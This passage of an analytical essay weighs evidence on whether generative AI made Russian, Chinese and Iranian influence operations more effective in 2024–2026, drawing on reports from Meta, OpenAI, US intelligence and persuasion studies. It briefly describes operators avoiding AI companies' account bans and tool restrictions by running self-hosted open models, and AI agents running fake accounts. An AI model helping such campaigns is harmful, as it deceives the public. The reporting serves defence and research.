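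CrowdStrike's evidence therefore shows that operators used AI, which was the easiest part of its 2024 forecast to get right. Another security company, Recorded Future (2025), was also describing production when it wrote in its review of the year that AI had helped states "scale up influence operations" as people voted in more than 70 countries.

### What others found

In an election security update on 23 September 2024, six weeks before the vote, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence called AI "a malign influence accelerant, not yet a revolutionary influence tool". US intelligence agencies thought the danger depended on whether foreign operators could get around the restrictions in commercial AI tools without being caught, build sophisticated models of their own, and target and spread the resulting content well. They judged that foreign operators were behind on all three.

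This assessment is close to Kurtz's description, "iterative", and it comes from people with access to secret intelligence. It also separates making content from spreading it, as Schneier did in 2023. But the agencies were judging foreign capabilities and do not study how American voters respond. The update also came too early to cover the last weeks of the campaign.

The best-known number comes from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. In December 2024 Nick Clegg, then its president of global affairs, reviewed that year's major elections, including those in the United States, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Britain and the European Union. He reported that AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of the misinformation that Meta's fact-checking partners rated during those election periods. He also wrote that Meta had removed about 20 new covert influence operations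 that year, and that the operators it tracked had made only incremental gains from generative AI.

The 1% figure is good evidence against the idea that recognisable deepfakes would flood social media, but weaker evidence about AI propaganda as a whole. It is a share of the items that fact-checkers chose to examine, so a fake with 5 million views could count the same as one with 50. Meta exempted politicians' own posts from fact-checking, and its figure does not cover X, where Green Cicada and the Russian network of invented people had their accounts.

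Text is a bigger gap, because a fact-checker can often tell that a video is synthetic but has little chance of proving that a language model reworded a news article or wrote a comment. Much of the three states' use of AI in 2024 was of this kind. Meta also had an interest in reporting a low number, because it develops AI models and critics had long blamed it for spreading falsehoods. In January 2025 it announced the end of its fact-checking programme in the United States, which removed the basis for repeating the calculation there.

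*Don't Panic (Yet)*, an essay by Simon and Altay (2025) for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, explained why the effect might be small even if AI content is more common than it looks. They examined several ways people feared AI could cause harm, including more misinformation, higher-quality misinformation and messages tailored to each reader, and concluded that the evidence did not yet justify the alarm.

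They argue that people have limited attention, and that those who want false stories that suit their views could already find plenty before generative AI. New stories mostly compete with existing ones. Higher quality also adds little, because crude falsehoods already work on receptive people and others tend to rely on sources they trust. Tailored messages have to reach the right person, and political persuasion is difficult even for campaigns with a lot of money and data.

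This bears directly on Meyers's prediction that AI would "democratize" high-quality disinformation. If supply was never the main constraint, letting more groups produce good material changes less than he expected. The argument fits what happened in 2024, when a staged video of a supposed hit-and-run reached far more people than a deepfake of Harris. However, the paper reviews existing research, much of which predates the newest models. It also describes typical effects across a whole population, and a small group can decide a close election. The "yet" in the title fairly reflects the limits of the evidence.

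### Could the harm have gone unseen?

The low figures may not settle the matter, partly because investigators tend to find the operations that malfunction, as Green Cicada did. They may therefore have missed some AI content. They are less likely to have missed a large effect, because an operation that reaches millions of people is harder to hide than one that reaches a few thousand.

Part of the result may be due to American officials, who seized domains and exposed fakes quickly, and to AI companies, which closed operators' accounts. Clegg reported that Meta's image generator had rejected 590,000 requests for pictures of Trump, Harris, Biden and their running mates in the month before election day. Most of those requests presumably came from ordinary users, and a state could use openly available models that block very few requests.

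If precautions did limit the campaigns' effect, then warnings like Meyers's deserve some credit, and the danger would return when the precautions lapse. But someone could defend any warning that does not come true in the same way. Supporting that defence would require a case in which someone stopped a campaign that was about to reach a large audience, and the public record for 2024 has few good candidates. CopyCop's AI-written articles, for example, spread little on social media even though the network kept adding sites.

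Damage to trust is the hardest possible effect to test. Researchers can use surveys to track falling trust over several years, but they cannot easily separate the influence of AI from that of partisan media or politicians. Once people know that convincing fakes exist, they may doubt genuine recordings, and politicians can exploit the doubt. In August 2024 Trump falsely claimed that a photograph of a large crowd waiting for Harris in Detroit was AI-generated. The case supports Meyers's general concern about deepfakes, but it has little to do with Russia, China or Iran, since no foreign operator had to make anything.

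## Has his forecast that AI influence operations would get worse come true?

Meyers's forecast has partly come true. In September 2025, he said that AI disinformation would "get a lot worse". Since then, Russian, Chinese and Iranian operators have found more uses for AI, and their better material has become harder to recognise as fake. A few false stories have reached large audiences. But nobody has shown that the operations change more minds than they did in 2024.

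### What Meyers forecast

Meyers made the forecast at Fal.Con, CrowdStrike's annual conference, in an interview covered in SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike stresses scaling AI for defense as adversaries weaponize new tools* (2025). He said sophisticated adversaries were using AI for disinformation "in multiple languages", and things would get a lot worse as AI got better at creating video. The interviewers worked for theCUBE, a paid media partner of the conference, although SiliconANGLE says sponsors have no control over what it publishes.

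Meyers didn't say when influence operations would get worse or by what measure. "Worse" could mean that operators produce more material, make it better, reach more people or persuade more of them. His forecast about hacking in the same conversation was easier to check. According to theCUBE Research's *Scanning the Adversary Landscape*, he thought an "explosion of exploits" might come within six to nine months, as AI agents learned to find software flaws and write code to attack them.

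Since then Meyers has talked mostly about hacking. The main AI figure in CrowdStrike's 2026 Global Threat Report, published on 24 February, was an 89% rise in attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" in 2025. This counts attacks by groups that use AI, which may include attacks where AI did nothing important, and it doesn't measure propaganda. *AI-powered Cyber-Attacks Up Significantly, Warns CrowdStrike* (Palmer, 2026) mentions disinformation once, in a list of attackers' uses of AI. CrowdStrike found, much as it had a year earlier, that AI was mainly improving existing methods.

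Meyers called the situation "an AI arms race" at the report's press briefing. On his podcast, he predicted that AI was "going to be the malware". CrowdStrike's notes for the podcast's ten episodes from late October 2025 to the report's release don't mention influence operations. He seems to have said little in public about the US midterm elections of November 2026.

### Moldova

His most specific forecast concerned Moldova. theCUBE Research paraphrased him as saying that the country's coming election was a likely flashpoint, where Moscow would step up disinformation and other efforts to destabilise the country. Moldovans voted on 28 September 2025, less than two weeks after the interview appeared. It was a safe prediction, because Russia had already worked against the pro-European government in the 2024 presidential election.

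A week before the vote, the BBC reported on a Russian-funded network that paid Moldovans to post propaganda and false stories. An undercover reporter joined its online training, where organisers told recruits to write posts with ChatGPT but not to use too much AI, so that the posts would feel "organic". The BBC found at least 90 TikTok accounts in the network, with more than 23 million views since January, in a country of about 2.4 million people. One person can account for many views, but the network clearly had an audience. AI helped with the writing, while paid locals supplied the accounts and knew what Moldovans would find believable.

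The governing pro-European party, PAS, won just over 50% of the vote and 55 of the 101 seats. The main pro-Russian bloc got about 24%. Meyers was right about the target, but Russia failed to get the government it wanted. The propaganda may still have had an effect. PAS lost eight of the 63 seats it had won in 2021, though there are many possible reasons for that.

### More material, and better material

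CopyCop, the Russian network that used AI to rewrite news in 2024, is the clearest case of growth. It launched more than 200 new websites in the first nine months of 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *The Register* (2025), an article about Recorded Future's findings. These sites brought the known total to at least 300, including 94 aimed at Germany's election in February 2025. Many of the new sites imitated American local news outlets. Others posed as fact-checkers writing in Turkish, Ukrainian or Swahili, and two aimed to exploit separatist feeling in Alberta, Canada.

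CopyCop's operators ran their own language models, based on Meta's openly available Llama 3. The researchers thought Russian military intelligence "almost certainly" paid for the servers. When operators run their own models, AI companies can't read their prompts or close their accounts. Adapting a free model also avoids the restrictions in commercial tools, which US intelligence agencies had named as an obstacle in 2024.

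However, Euromaidan Press listed only six of the sites as having appeared on social media. The others may have had some readers through search engines, but the count of 200 websites doesn't show how many people they reached.

The number of posts by fake accounts on X seems to have fallen. Two Six Technologies found that pro-Russian and pro-Chinese networks roughly halved their posts between 2024 and 2026, according to VPN Central's *Russian and Chinese Influence Networks Use AI to Look More Human Online*. Over the same period, the accounts used more images and languages and posted at a slower, more human pace. The real fall may be smaller, since accounts that look more human are harder to detect.

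Platforms' own figures don't establish whether the operations have got worse either. In 2026 X removed a network of about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, 40 times the size of Green Cicada, the network of mostly dormant accounts from 2024. Renée DiResta, who studies influence operations at Georgetown University, described it as X's first public takedown in years. Her *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* makes clear that outsiders had little information in the meantime. The takedown may therefore reflect X's return to public reporting as much as an increase in Chinese activity.

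Operators have also given AI more of the work. In *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns*, Frenkel, Tan and Volz (2026) reported for The New York Times that Iran, China and groups in Israel had combined Chinese open models with AI agents, programs that can operate software and complete tasks on their own. Hundreds of agents opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok, filled them with false posts and coordinated their messages with very little human help. This is close to what Meyers meant in 2024 when he said AI would "democratize" disinformation. The campaigns were crude, but they caught the attention of US intelligence.

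#### What the Russian and Iranian operators achieved with ChatGPT

The best evidence on quality comes from OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, an 8 October 2026 report on Russian and Iranian campaigns whose accounts the company had banned. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and pitched articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran to real publications, using ChatGPT to polish long articles and prepare the pitches. About a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles, and one outlet had almost 2 million Facebook followers, according to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*.

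An outlet's follower count doesn't show how many people read a particular article. Some of the articles appeared in a section of the American site Daily Kos where anyone can post, but editors judged the others good enough to print, which is a harder test than posting them on a fake site. Darren Linvill, who co-directs the Media Forensics Hub at Clemson University, said in NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) that an Iranian operation would have struggled much more with this a few years ago. The same operators also generated batches of social media comments, which got few likes, views or replies.

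The Russian campaign had more visible results and relied less on AI. Its operators targeted Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there, and ran a fake research institute whose local employees apparently didn't know who they were working for. The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors. They also used it to make fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, some of which spread widely enough to draw official denials. But OpenAI said AI-made fakes were a minority of the workload.

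In one of these internal reports, the operators said they had used a fake email address to impersonate a regional education authority in Peru. They claimed to have tricked schools into holding events on Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement killed Poles and Jews during the Second World War. A Peruvian outlet reported that one such event took place. After a Polish report about it, a far-right member of the European Parliament suggested banning people who professed support for Bandera from entering the country.

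OpenAI rated the operation Category 5, the first it had disrupted at that level, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The scale runs from one to six and measures how far an operation spreads. The rating reflects a politician's public response and is weak evidence of how many people believed the story. The operators' own reports are also poor evidence, since OpenAI caught them taking credit for events they hadn't caused. The widest-reaching operation OpenAI had found depended on a deceptive email that someone could have written without AI.

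OpenAI concluded that the two campaigns "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier. The Russian group in its earlier report, *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), also promoted an institution, a self-described "expert community" in Israel. Recorded Future's *AI Has Enhanced Iran's Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict* similarly concluded that AI had "almost certainly" enhanced Iran's tactics but had not changed the strategy behind them.

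### Distribution, and the 2026 midterms

Schneier argued in 2023 that distribution was the hard part of propaganda, and it still is for most fake accounts. In Two Six Technologies' *More Sophistication, Less Slop*, the typical Russian or Chinese account got one like, share or other response for every 3 to 50 posts. Each year the researchers also found about 15 pro-Russian accounts that had tens of thousands of followers and averaged 17 to 22 responses per post. Some of those responses came from other fake accounts. Graphika's *Cheap Tricks* also describes AI-enabled operations that grew quickly and cheaply but got minimal engagement.

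Before the midterms, Drozdiak (2026) reported in the Bloomberg article *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* that all three states were active, Russia most aggressively. Her sources, who included people familiar with US intelligence, worried that operators might use AI to plan large campaigns against the vote, but it was unclear whether anyone was doing so.

On 20 October, a video falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for the Senate in Texas, of misconduct. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the video was probably AI-generated, and more than 850,000 people viewed it in its first day, before X suspended the account that posted it. Graphika and other researchers linked it to Storm-1516, the Russian group behind many of the staged videos of 2024.

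This is the kind of fake Meyers had in mind when he mentioned video. But in 2024 a video about Tim Walz, probably by Storm-1516, made a very similar accusation and drew more than five times as many views in a day. Two videos can't establish a trend, and X's suspension may have limited the later one's views. They suggest, though, that the accusation and the accounts that share it matter more than the technology.

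The chatbots' response was newer. About a day after the video appeared, Google's and Microsoft's AI tools were repeating its claim to users who asked about it. Jessica Brandt, who formerly directed the US government's centre on foreign influence, explained that a new falsehood can fill a gap before reliable sources cover the subject, and a chatbot then draws on whatever exists for its answer. She thought Storm-1516 might have benefited by accident. Nobody has published how many people asked the chatbots about Talarico, so the claim's reach through them is unknown.

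Official defences had also become weaker. DiMolfetta's sources said the federal government was cooperating less with its state and industry partners before the midterms. The Trump administration had already cut the election-disinformation work of CISA, the agency that helps protect elections. If fakes now take longer to expose, influence operations have become more dangerous for a reason unrelated to better AI.

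Influence operations do best when somebody else spreads their message. OpenAI found that false stories placed in established outlets appeared to reach more people than those spread by fake social media accounts. Linvill and his colleague Patrick Warren told Jackson and Hendrix (2026), in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, that they had measured something similar for Storm-1516 by following 11 invented stories about luxury purchases by Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, and his wife. Russia spread these stories on X with the help of influencers.

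Their method relied on unusual words. Almost nobody used "Cartier" in a post about Zelenskyy until the Russians claimed his wife had spent a million dollars on the brand's jewellery, so the researchers could count what share of posts about him contained the word before and after the story appeared. On average, about 8% of the conversation about Zelenskyy on X in the following week concerned the false story.

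This is much better evidence of reach than a count of websites, but it doesn't isolate what AI contributed, and a keyword count can include people who are mocking the story. Linvill argues that Russia mostly wants to change what people talk about, partly because politicians may mistake the conversation for public opinion. Propaganda could plausibly work this way without persuading anyone, but 8% of a conversation isn't evidence that a politician acted on it.

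### Persuasion

CrowdStrike supports its claim about AI's "powerful persuasive capability" with research that didn't test deception. On a web page about its 2025 report, it cites a 2024 study in which "three short conversations with ChatGPT" weakened belief in conspiracy theories for three months. The description fits an experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. More than 2,000 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it, and the model answered their reasons with evidence. Belief fell by about 20% on average.

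CrowdStrike got the direction of the effect right but two details wrong. Each person had one three-round conversation, and the researchers followed them for two months. More importantly, the AI was correcting false beliefs, and a fact-checker rated nearly all of its sampled claims as true. David Rand, one of the researchers, discussed this kind of evidence-based dialogue in *The Persuasion Machine* (Rozenshtein, DiResta and Rand, 2026). The experiment shows that a chatbot can change minds with accurate arguments, but it can't show that a hostile state would do as well with lies.

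Newer experiments leave little doubt that AI can persuade people in conversation. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) compared leading models with champion debaters and professional political canvassers in nearly 20,000 text conversations about policy. The models moved people's views about 5 points more than the experts did, according to *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026). They also got people to donate more real money to charity. Tadepalli describes another study in which AI conversations with voters before American, Canadian and Polish elections had effects several times larger than those of typical political advertisements.

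An influence operation rarely gets a conversation of this kind, because its targets usually came online to do something else. People who choose to talk to a model give it several minutes of attention and explain what they think, so it can answer their actual objections and try again if the first answer fails. A post on X gets a glance and makes the same case to everyone who sees it. A fake news site can't respond to a reader's doubts, and most people never visit it. Participants in an experiment have also agreed to take part, whereas a propagandist must first find people and hold their interest.

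Felix Simon, an Oxford researcher, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which works by deceiving them (*AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, 2026). A chatbot that argues openly for a policy is persuading, while a Russian site posing as a Texas newspaper is manipulating, so the results of one are a poor guide to the results of the other.

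Social media agents could narrow this gap. An agent that holds long, patient conversations with strangers under a false name would resemble the chatbots in the experiments much more than CopyCop does. Finding willing listeners would still be difficult, but thousands of agents could try at little cost. The crude campaigns that US officials described in September 2026 show that creating and running the accounts already works.

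Tadepalli finds no evidence so far of large-scale AI persuasion outside experiments. A year earlier, Jacob Shapiro, a political scientist who tracks influence campaigns, had also reported little evidence of major effects, according to CREST's *Disinformation* (2025). In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that generative AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign campaigns, and gives examples of propagandists who already depend on it. Iranian state propagandists used Anthropic's model Claude to draft the doctrine for their influence campaigns, and a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, a Russian state outlet, used it to produce articles. But she considers it still an open question whether such campaigns influence public opinion.
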